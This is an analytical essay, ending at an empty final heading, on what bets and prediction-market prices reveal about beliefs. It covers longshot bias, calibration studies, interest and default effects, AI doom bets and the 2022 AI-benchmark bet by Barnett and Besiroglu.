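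The correction also assumes that the margin is proportionally the same on both sides. In data on 56,004 professional tennis matches from 2011 to 2022, Whelan found that gamblers lost more per dollar bet on unlikely winners, so dividing by the total still overstates those players' chances. Whelan argues that bookmakers dislike the risk of a large payout and offer worse odds on long shots to compensate.

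Fees on prediction markets can have a similar effect. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the event's true chance. Adding fees on winnings generally moves the price away from that chance, but adding equal trading fees on both sides of a contract does not.

### How well recent prices have forecast events

A market is well calibrated if events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time, events priced at 20 cents about 20%, and so on. Bürgi and colleagues checked this using 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts between the exchange's launch in 2021 and April 2025. Prices forecast events fairly well and became more accurate as the closing date approached. But on average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a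 small profit.

A small error in probability can cause such a large loss. A 5-cent ticket that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of its price on average, although the price is wrong by only two percentage points.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They found that the average loss on tickets priced below 10 cents depended on how they calculated the average.

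- Buyers lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8 cents.
- When every question counted equally, they lost 6.3%.
- When the researchers grouped related questions, such as those about each candidate in one election, and counted every group equally, buyers gained 4.1%.

The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports. By all three methods, prices below 10 cents and above 90 cents were wrong by less than one percentage point on average.

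The errors can be much larger in the middle of the range. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Political prices were too close to 50 cents on both exchanges. On Kalshi, a price of 70 cents a week before the result corresponded to a chance of about 83%. In the last two days before the result, sports prices were nearly right, while weather prices were too extreme.

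These samples provide less evidence than the same number of independent trades would, because every trade in a contract shares one outcome. The 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi that Le studied came from only 6,609 contracts. Bürgi and colleagues, who counted each contract at most once a day, found a weaker bias in politics than in most other categories. I therefore trust the direction of Le's political result more than the 83% figure.

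### Good forecasts and individual beliefs

Calibration compares prices with outcomes, without using anyone's beliefs. Alex Tabarrok made a similar point about Manski's argument in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004). He wrote that supporters of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well, and that Manski had not challenged that claim.

Suppose every trader in one market thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening. In another market, 30% of traders are almost certain that the event will happen and 70% are almost certain that it won't. If the traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, the price is about 30 cents in both markets. If such events happen 30% of the time, both markets are calibrated, but the price in the second is far from what any trader believes.

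Real opinions vary widely too. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared market prices with 1.4 million probabilities that contestants had given for American football games, about 1,320 per game. Prices were close to the contestants' average, but individual probabilities ranged from 0 to 1. In a survey that asked Americans how likely a share fund was to gain at least 10% in a year, the average answer was 31% and the standard deviation was 25 percentage points.

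An accurate price may reveal very little about most traders. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the finance researcher Roberto Gomez-Cram describes a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion in trades from 2023 to 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. The majority did most of the trading, lost money to this minority and did not make prices more accurate.

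An observer needs to see a trader's own purchases to learn about that trader's credence. If a logarithmic trader with $100 and no outside stake buys 168 Yes tickets at 48 cents, the formula for x gives a credence of 0.90. If the trader has $1,000, the same purchase gives a credence of 0.52. Neither figure is reliable if the trader plans to sell before the event. Someone who expects the price to reach 55 cents next week has a good reason to buy at 48 cents, even with a credence of 0.30.

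## Bets that pay late, or on events after which money may be worthless

A trader who holds a ticket until the event gives up what the money would have earned elsewhere. Over a week the loss is trivial, but over ten years it can influence the decision to bet more than the trader's opinion of the event does.

### Interest and default

The Long Now Foundation launched a registry of public wagers called Long Bets in 2002. Both sides put up the same sum, the foundation invests it, and the winner's chosen charity receives the whole amount. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* estimates that the fund earns 3% a year at best, while the same money would earn about 7% in shares. A person who stakes $1 for t years gives up 1.07^t dollars for a chance p of winning 2 × 1.03^t dollars, so the break-even probability is

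p = ½ × (1.07/1.03)^t.

The minimum credence that justifies betting is 0.54 for a two-year bet and 0.73 for a ten-year bet. Beyond about 18 years it is greater than 1, so even someone certain of winning would do better to buy shares. Two people with credences of 0.70 and 0.30 disagree sharply, but neither should take a ten-year bet on these terms. An observer who inferred from their refusals that both credences were close to 0.50 would be wrong by about 0.20 for each person.

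Delay has this effect only because both sides hand over their money at the start. Suppose Maria and Tom's bet is about rain in Lisbon on a day ten years from now, and nobody pays until then. At an interest rate of 4%, the $80 she might win is worth about $54 today, and the $20 she might lose is worth about $14. Both sums shrink in the same proportion, so her break-even probability is still 0.20.

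The trouble with a handshake is that the loser may not pay. If a person risks a dollars to win w dollars, and s is the chance that the opponent pays up after losing, the break-even probability rises from a/(a + w) to

a/(a + sw).

If Maria thinks there is a 70% chance that Tom would pay, she needs a credence of 20/76, or about 0.26. The relevant chance is the chance that Tom pays if she wins, which may be much lower than his usual reliability. For example, a banker who has always paid his debts may be unable to pay someone who wins a bet that a banking crisis will happen.

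### Why distant prices drift towards 50 cents

Prediction markets prevent default by collecting the whole prize in advance. If a Yes ticket that pays $1 costs x dollars, its buyer ties up x dollars and the buyer of the matching No ticket ties up 1 − x dollars. Unless the price is 50 cents, one side ties up more money and so loses more interest.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how this affects prices. If a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to b dollars by the payment date, a risk-neutral trader with credence p buys Yes at price x only if p > bx, and buys No only if 1 − p > b(1 − x). Anyone with a credence between 1 − b(1 − x) and bx stays out.

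Suppose money would grow by 10% before the event, so b is 1.1, and a Yes ticket costs 80 cents. The lost interest is 8 cents on a Yes ticket and 2 cents on a No ticket, so Yes buyers need a credence above 0.88 and No buyers need one below 0.78. A trader at 0.86 thinks Yes is underpriced but doesn't buy it, while a trader at 0.76 still buys No. If opinion is more concentrated just above the price than just below it, more Yes buyers than No buyers drop out, and the price falls towards 50 cents. By the same reasoning, a price of 20 cents would rise.

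The fall in price can be small even when most traders leave. Suppose traders have equal budgets, and their credences run from 0.70 to 0.90 in a triangular distribution that peaks at 0.80. Without any delay, the price is about 77 cents. With b at 1.1, it is 76 cents, although 73% of the traders no longer buy anything. The effect is larger near the ends of the scale. No trader in this model would pay more than 1/1.1 dollars, or 91 cents, for a ticket that was certain to win.

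Page and Clemen tested the theory on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets that opened on the Intrade exchange between 2002 and 2007. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In politics, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The errors were larger more than 100 days before the result than later. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it would have earned almost 10% on average in the later half of the markets, but a trader with a discount rate of 25% would have gained nothing.

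Delay may not explain all of this. Prices very close to $0 and $1 were accurate, although the model predicts no trade there. Page and Clemen suspected that the people who still traded at those prices enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. Bürgi and colleagues found that modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities were enough to reproduce the similar pattern on Kalshi.

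Paying interest on tickets is the obvious remedy. Kalshi began paying it in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so by early 2026 no two-year market had run its full course under the new rules. Maresca therefore simulated such markets with AI agents based on the language model GPT-5.2. Each of the 400 sessions had ten agents with $10,000 each, which they could spend on tickets or keep for a safe investment and a risky one. The event's true chance was either 5% or 95%, and each agent received 200 random draws made with that chance.

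| Time until payment | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

The delay added 0.72 percentage points to the error. Interest removed 0.60 points of that, or about 83%, though this is a rough figure because the reduction had a standard error of nearly 0.3 points. Maresca had expected a bias of around 6 points based on theory. Real markets may behave differently, because the agents all had good information and Maresca left out the most cautious type, who rarely bought tickets in pilot runs. But the results resemble the triangular example, in which delay drives away traders much more than it moves the price.

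### Paying the believer first

Interest can't compensate someone who bets that the world will end. In the formula for Elena's price, the marginal utility of money after the end of the world is zero, so a ticket that pays if the world ends is worth nothing to her at any credence short of certainty. She would sell such tickets for a cent each, and an observer would conclude that she was almost sure the world wouldn't end.

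The sceptic can get round this by paying first. In a bet announced by Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date. If Yudkowsky is right, he can still spend the $100 before the world ends.

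Let d be Yudkowsky's credence that the world will end in this way. Suppose that he spends the $100 at once and that, apart from the risk of doom, he discounts later payments at a real interest rate of r a year, meaning a rate on top of inflation. He expects to gain if $100 is more than (1 − d) × 200/(1 + r)^13, so his break-even probability is

d = 1 − (1 + r)^13/2.

Without interest it is 0.50, as the two sums suggest. The next table shows how quickly it falls and compares the bet with a similar one that lasts three years and eight months.

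| Real interest rate | Break-even, 13 years | Break-even, 3 years 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 10% | Worth taking at any credence | 0.29 |

The same figure is an upper limit for Caplan, if he expects Yudkowsky to repay him. At 3% interest, Yudkowsky's credence in doom would be at least 0.27 and Caplan's at most 0.27. At 5%, the dividing line is 0.06, so plenty of people who think doom unlikely could take Yudkowsky's side. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his $100 by 2030 without betting.

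He also has to consider default. If he thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay even though the world survived, then at 3% interest he should have accepted only if his credence in doom was below about 0.08. One reader pointed out that the two risks are related, since Yudkowsky's ability to repay may depend on how firmly he believes that the end is coming.

Yudkowsky's motive makes even the lower bound doubtful. He wrote in the comments that he had recently lost two bets of several thousand dollars, while Caplan had won all of his. He hoped to exploit this by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

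### Grilo and Colbourn

Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a much larger bet in 2024. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports and which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. At the time, Grilo chose The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

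Both men also stated their beliefs, which we can compare with the odds. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn expected AI with general human abilities within five years, thought it about 90% likely to be fatal, and gave himself roughly a 50% chance of never having to repay. In the table, his break-even probability is 0.40 at a 5% discount rate, so an observer who used that rate would have inferred his belief correctly.

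That may be luck, because Colbourn gave other reasons for betting. He wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and thought €10,000 would do PauseAI more good in 2024 than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027. He also expected his investments to more than double by then if the world survived. Someone who can double their money over the period has a break-even probability of zero, and would gain from these terms without believing in doom.

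Grilo mainly needed to know whether Colbourn would pay. Shares that return 5% a year would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the period, so Grilo needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000. He expected about 90%. A commenter objected that someone who really believes the world is probably doomed, and that money might save it, has every reason to spend the money now and worry about the debt later. Colbourn replied that such short-term thinking had helped create the danger.

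He had looked for ways to guarantee payment in similar bets. But he had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable, and one backed by cryptocurrency would have required him to lock up far more than he owed. Any such guarantee makes the bet less attractive to the believer. If Colbourn had to set aside €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have €10,000 less to use before the end of the world.

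Other commenters worried that if people accept poor terms to publicise a cause, observers will learn less from bets about what anyone believes. Colbourn denied that his terms were poor, citing his 50% chance of not repaying and the returns he expected. Both points can be right, since the terms may have suited him for reasons that have little to do with how likely he thought doom was.

In 2026 Colbourn made a smaller bet with Caplan. He received $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The repayment is double the amount received, as in Yudkowsky's bet, but it is due in less than four years, so at 3% interest Colbourn's break-even probability is about 0.44, compared with 0.27 for Yudkowsky.

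### Whether an ordinary loan would be better

Commenting on Caplan's 2017 announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. This makes it seriously difficult to infer Yudkowsky's credence in doom from the terms. If he could borrow $100 at a real rate of 3%, he would owe $147 in 2030, instead of the $200 he would owe under the bet. The loan is better than the bet if the world survives and just as good if it doesn't, so he should prefer it whatever his credence in doom.

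Colbourn's bet with Grilo amounts to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. One critic suggested that Colbourn could borrow €10,000 elsewhere and repay about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that banks had refused him a mortgage because he had no stable income. He said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise, he could lose his collateral if prices fell, and an ordinary loan would attract no publicity. Grilo added that access to cheap credit doesn't justify refusing a bet that would still be worth taking after borrowing. Someone who expects doom should keep borrowing until further loans cost as much as the bet, and then both borrow and bet.

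A prepaid bet works like a loan, so a believer may refuse one because they can borrow on better terms elsewhere, or accept one because they have no other source of credit. An observer can't infer anything about the person's credence from that choice without knowing the rate at which they can borrow.

Caplan sees the lack of borrowing as evidence in itself. He remarked in 2026 that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. But someone with a moderate fear of doom has less reason to borrow than this suggests. A person who puts a 20% chance on doom within four years expects to repay 80% of any four-year debt. Ignoring other reasons to prefer money now, borrowing is attractive to them only if the total interest is below 25%, or about 5.7% a year. A risk-averse person would also dislike the 80% chance of surviving with the debt. Caplan's observation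 is better evidence against claimed credences of 80% or 90%, although people who hope to prevent the catastrophe have reasons to stay solvent too.

### What interest rates show about expectations of AI

If a bet on doom is a loan, interest rates may already reflect what people think about doom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument using rates from the end of 2022. Suppose you believe there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that your income will otherwise stay the same. If you borrow $10 at zero interest, you expect to repay $5. You would want to borrow until the interest rate reached 100%. If enough people thought this way, they would borrow more and lend less, and rates would rise.

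People who expect AI to make them rich also have little reason to save. Economists combine the two effects in the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including the chance that they will be dead), g is economic growth, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

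Chow and colleagues put published forecasts into a model of this kind that allows for uncertainty. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and 5.9% if the yearly chance of its arrival is 2% at first and 4% later. A 50% chance by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points to the rate without AI, and a 50% chance by 2027 would add 13. The actual rate in the United States was 1.6%. They concluded that investors either thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years or were making an enormous mistake, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing or by betting against government bonds.

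Even if the model is right, the interest rate shows little about what people expect AI to do. Raising the chance that transformative AI is fatal from 0% to 100% moves the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Chow and colleagues also note that the argument is the same for fast and slow takeoffs, because it depends on how rich people expect to be by the time the loan is due.

Some of the evidence supports them. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and found that higher growth expectations raised long-term real rates. They had much less evidence about extinction, and relied on how individuals respond to the risk of dying. For example, when a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more.

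One commenter called the original post a trap for people who treat prices as slightly mystical. The commenter argued that prices can reflect only what traders think about, and that hardly any traders had a probability of transformative AI in mind when they bought bonds. Others replied that the arguments were public and the possible profits huge, so somebody would have acted on them. But traders who know the arguments may still not act on them. According to commenters, the trading firm Jane Street was well aware of the debate about AI, yet it does not make bets on interest rates that might take years to pay.

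Critics also pointed out that betting against bonds has the problem prepayment was meant to solve, because the trade pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this but say that borrowing to spend now avoids the problem. The critics reply that one person's extra spending cannot move world interest rates, and that tens of millions of people would have to do the same. On this view, a well-informed minority could be sure that doom was coming without noticeably affecting interest rates.

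Economists also disagree about whether expecting AI-driven growth raises or lowers interest rates, which makes those rates a poor measure of the expectation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing, so its effect on saving is unclear. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that new products could keep extra money valuable even to people who had become much richer. One reply there accepts this as a weakness in the argument from interest rates, but argues that money would probably still lose value to such people, so low rates remain some evidence against widespread expectations of AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports Maresca's finding, from a model, that the safe interest rate could fall almost to zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%.

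Ordinary economic news can also hide changes in belief. A lender who came to think the world had a 2% chance of ending each year would want roughly two percentage points more interest. The US 30-year real rate rose by about that much during 2022, and Chow and colleagues attributed the rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy.

### Settling a long bet early

People betting with one another on the distant future could avoid much of the delay by agreeing to settle before the answer is known. Tamay Besiroglu proposed a contract for this in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022). Suppose Anna and Karl disagree about whether something will happen by 2060. Each stakes $500, and Anna will receive the $1,000 if it happens.

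1. After five years, each privately reports a credence to an intermediary, who announces both at once. Anna reports 0.80 and Karl reports 0.60.
2. Either of them may then end the bet. The average report is 0.70, so Anna's side is now worth $700, and Karl pays her $200.
3. To discourage false reports, each must accept a further bet from the other at the odds they have just reported.
4. If neither ends the bet, they repeat the process every five years.

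Dagon, a commenter on LessWrong, doubted that this would work, since people bet because they disagree and often think the other person reasons badly. If nothing testable happens in five years, there is no reason to expect their opinions to move closer to the truth.

Another commenter, Michael St Jules, thought people might manipulate the contract, or that its payments might mislead observers. Suppose Anna's credence was 0.90 from the start and Karl's was 0.45, and neither learns anything in five years. Their honest reports average 0.675, so Karl owes Anna $175. She receives this only because she got generous odds at the beginning, but an observer might think the evidence had moved in her favour. Besiroglu replied that in any bet, whoever gets better odds expects to earn more. That is a fair defence of the contract as a wager, but the payment still doesn't show whose view the evidence supports.

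The further bet must also be large enough to deter exaggeration. Suppose again that Anna believes 0.80 and Karl believes 0.60, and that the further bet is on a ticket that pays $200 if the event happens. If Anna reports 1.00, she gains $100 in the settlement. Karl then sells her the ticket for $200 when she thinks it is worth $160, so she comes out $60 ahead by exaggerating.

Besiroglu wanted the further bets to be large for this reason, but large bets create the opposite temptation. Suppose the ticket pays $1,000 and Anna, who values it at $800, reports 0.61. She loses $95 in the settlement, but Karl, who believes 0.60, is still willing to sell her the ticket for $610. She gains $190 on the purchase, so hiding most of her confidence leaves her $95 ahead. De Finetti's method has this weakness when a forecaster knows which side the customer will take, and after five years of argument Anna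 probably knows.

St Jules suggested using a market in which people can sell their bets early, or betting on how the odds on a forecasting site will change. Such bets pay sooner, but they depend on what other people come to believe. Dagon preferred to look for near-term events on which the two sides' theories disagree. The 2022 offer of bets on AI benchmarks cited Besiroglu's contract, but the bets were closer to Dagon's approach.

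## The 2022 bet offer on AI benchmarks

Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett made the offer in April 2022 in a LessWrong post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They were answering a user who had just published *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

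The user had read several new papers that week, including Google's on its language model PaLM, and now saw a more than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years. A day after the offer, the user withdrew the call for alarm but stood by their claims about how soon AI might reach roughly human level.

### The seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of them would happen by a deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, they wanted odds of 3 to 1 in their favour, so the other side would have to risk $3 to win $1.

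| Milestone | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | An AI scores more than 80% in every subject |
| A very large training run | A lab trains one model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices |
| MATH, a set of school competition problems | An AI scores more than 90% without a calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems at the first attempt |
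| International Mathematical Olympiad | An AI performs well enough for a gold medal |
| Household robot | A robot washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed, with errors in fewer than 1% of trials |
| Tesla's self-driving software | The software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The bet had detailed rules for each benchmark. For the International Math Olympiad, Barnett and Besiroglu adopted Christiano's criteria. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, these criteria required the AI to be built before the contest and to work within its time limits. Barnett and Besiroglu also excluded scores from models that had trained on the test questions. Anyone who didn't want to wait years for a result could use Besiroglu's early-settlement contract, renewed every two years.

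Whoever accepted was betting that at least two of the seven milestones would happen. If all the conditions for reading odds hold, that person's credence was above 0.50 for the 2026 bet and above 0.75 for the 2030 bet.

An observer can infer little from these figures about any single milestone. Suppose someone gives each of the seven a 34% chance of happening by 2030. If the milestones are independent, the chance of at least two is 75%, just enough to make the bet fair. If general progress in AI drives all of them, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance of at least two is 34%. The actual link between them was presumably somewhere between these extremes. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each milestone but want opposite sides of the bet because they disagree about how closely the milestones are linked.

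### Whether refusing contradicted the post

One reader objected that the offer didn't conflict with the post it was meant to answer. The user who wrote the post had put a little over 30% on dangerous AI, and a person could easily believe that without putting 75% on two milestones being met, as the 2030 bet required. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should put much more than 30% on them. They thought it would be baffling if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems.

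They were right that the milestones deserved a higher probability than dangerous AI did, but that probability didn't have to be as high as 75%. Suppose a reader puts 30% on dangerous AI before 2030 and is certain that at least two milestones would happen first. Let m be the reader's credence that at least two will happen by 2030 if dangerous AI doesn't arrive.

1. The reader's overall credence in at least two milestones is 0.30 + 0.70m.
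2. This is above 0.75 only if m is above 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64.

So the reader must also think the milestones will probably happen if AI stays safe. In April 2022 a reasonable person could doubt that, because OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 45% on MMLU and the best published score on MATH was 6.9%.

The assumption that dangerous AI would guarantee the milestones favors Barnett and Besiroglu. The user who wrote the original post said that only MMLU and APPS seemed likely in the world they had imagined, though the two mathematics milestones were also plausible. They explained that an AI might become dangerous by being good at writing software, yet understand the physical world too poorly to drive a car or handle plates. If dangerous AI would meet two milestones only 80% of the time, m has to be above 0.73.

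Barnett and Besiroglu also pointed to their even-money bet for 2026. But three to seven years from April 2022 meant April 2025 to April 2029, mostly after that bet's deadline. If the 30% is spread evenly over those four years, less than 6 percentage points fall before 2026. To accept the bet, the reader would then need a credence of about 0.47 that two milestones would happen by 2026 without dangerous AI. Someone could hold the post's view and refuse both bets without contradicting themselves.

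### What the winnings would be worth

Readers also complained that winning would do them little good, since the milestones might come shortly before a catastrophe. Suppose money is worth a fraction w as much to a person if at least two milestones happen as it is otherwise. A person with credence p who risks $1,500 to win $500 gains on average if 500pw is greater than 1,500(1 − p), which means that

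p > 3/(3 + w).

For the even-money bet, the threshold is 1/(1 + w).

| Value of money if two milestones happen | Credence needed, 2026 bet | Credence needed, 2030 bet |
|---|---|---|
| The same as otherwise | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters as much | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Half as much | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| A quarter as much | 0.80 | 0.92 |

A single value of w is a simplification, because money would keep its value if AI reached the milestones without causing a disaster. Suppose the reader who puts 30% on dangerous AI is certain that it would bring the milestones, and that money would be worthless to them afterwards. They should then bet as if only the other 70% mattered. They need m to be at least 0.75 there to accept the bet, which means an overall credence in the milestones of at least 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.83. An observer who took their refusal to mean a credence of at most 0.75 could be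 wrong by up to 0.08.

Some readers suggested that the sceptics should pay first, as Caplan had. Another objected that the 2030 bet locked up money for eight years in return for a 33% gain. That is about 3.7% a year, so even someone certain of winning would do better with an investment that earned 5%. But the published terms didn't require a deposit, so the objection applies only to people who would have set the $1,500 aside.

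### The two takers

Two people's bets used up the $1,000. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline.

Helm-Burger's credence in at least two milestones by 2030 may have been 0.75 or lower, because he wasn't betting only for the money. When a reader suggested a prepaid version, he answered that he wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously, and that the money would hardly affect how he lived. Ruth, the newspaper columnist, had the same sums at stake, and publicity worth $200 to her lowered her threshold to 0.65. But someone who minds losses twice as much as they enjoy equal gains would need a credence of 0.86 to make the same bet. Without knowing how strongly each motive affected Helm-Burger, an observer can't tell whether his odds overstate or understate his credence.

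People who expect AI to advance quickly may also have outside stakes. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine learning engineer offered to risk $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. The engineer couldn't afford a larger bet because they had left a well-paid job for AI safety research, and they described the lost income as already "tied up in a bet against the universe". If AI advances slowly, a person in this position will have given up years of pay for an emergency that didn't come, and may need money more. If a dollar would be worth 25% more to them in that case, w is 0.8, and their threshold for the 2030 bet rises to 0.79.

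### What Barnett believed

The odds are even more misleading about what Barnett believed. When he announced the two bets, he wrote that he had a more than 50% chance of losing the one for 2030, even though he seemed to be betting that AI would make little progress.

This was consistent. He and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500, so their break-even probability of winning was 500/2,000, or 0.25. If Barnett thought they had a 40% chance, the expected gain was

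0.40 × 1,500 − 0.60 × 500 = 300 dollars.

By accepting the bet, he showed that his credence in winning was at least 0.25, provided he had no other motive. He said it was below 0.50, so his credence that at least two milestones would happen by 2030 was between 0.50 and 0.75. Only the upper limit can be inferred from the odds; the lower limit comes from his own statement. His credence could have been 0.70 and Helm-Burger's 0.80, in which case both thought the milestones would probably happen.

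Several readers concluded that Barnett expected AGI soon. He replied that AI could do well on benchmarks long before it transformed the economy, and that he had chosen benchmarks because they were fairly neutral between fast and slow takeoff views.

### How the bets ended

Barnett's confidence fell within months. In June 2022 Google announced that Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, had scored more than 50% on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. He then gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 one. These were the break-even probabilities, so on average he no longer expected to gain from either bet.

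He said he had learned mainly that the MATH test was easy, not that language models were unexpectedly good at mathematics, so he shortened his AGI timeline by only a few years. His odds in April had relied on other people's descriptions of how hard MATH was. One reader thought he should have shortened his timeline further, since the result also showed that existing models could do more than people had realised.

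By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose the bet. In December he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that, because of ChatGPT, he now saw long chains of reasoning as less of an obstacle to language models than he had before. He also thought he had underestimated how quickly companies might increase their spending on training. His median date for AI to transform the economy, with world output growing by more than 30% in a year, was now about 2047.

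In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, and readers began to say that Barnett had lost. He pointed out that this average didn't guarantee 80% in each of the 57 subjects. Another reader thought that a planned British supercomputer costing £900 million would meet the condition for a training run, but the rules required a single run to cost $1 billion. Barnett remarked that he didn't look forward to years of such arguments. He conceded on 16 March, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

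Both expected to lose, so they conceded without waiting for proof that two milestones had happened. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor". Conceding a $500 even-money bet with a 5% chance of winning costs $50 on average, because it gives up a 5% chance of being $1,000 better off. Barnett may have thought that a fair price for ending the matter, so his concession doesn't show exactly how likely he thought he was to win. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet, and traders on a related question gave them a 2% chance of winning the 2030 bet.

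Shortly before he conceded, Barnett went through the milestones one at a time and said he was shocked by how poorly he had reasoned about almost all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years, and guessing alone gives 25% |
| Training run | The computing used was doubling every six months, fast enough to reach the threshold easily |
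| MATH | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| APPS | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests |
| Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty of a gold medal |
| Robot | The prediction still seemed right |
| Tesla | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so the distance was not very long |

He may have been too hard on himself about MMLU. A reader pointed out that ordinary people score about 35% on it and experts about 90%, so 80% was still a demanding target.

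### Which milestones happened

The two mathematics milestones were enough to decide both bets. AI models had passed 90% on MATH before 2026. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think officially reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points that year. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to score all 42 in July 2026.

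A determined opponent could still have disputed the MATH result. In 2024 researchers found signs that some models had seen its questions during training, which would have disqualified them under the bet's rules. Part of the evidence was that models did worse when the numbers in the problems were changed. One reader replied that such changes can make a problem harder for anyone, because its author chose the original numbers to work out neatly. Even if some models had seen the questions, an AI that can win gold at the Olympiad can solve school competition problems it hasn't seen.

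Some of the others are harder to check. GPT-5 has the highest average on LLM Stats' *MMLU Leaderboard*, at 92.5%, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. Researchers found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, so a model that knew all the right answers might have failed that subject. A LessWrong member who reviewed the bet about three years after the offer counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met, which would include MMLU and APPS. Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so outsiders have to estimate whether any has reached $1 billion.

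The same member noted that the two physical milestones had not yet been met. The rules for the robot required a public video or report with an error rate, so an impressive demonstration would not have been enough. Tesla's software still needed a driver's supervision in 2026, according to TechYes' *Elon musk tesla fsd unsupervised missed goals* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the company, said the software needed 10 billion miles of driving before it could work unsupervised, and it had a little over 7 billion.

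### Why so few people took the bet

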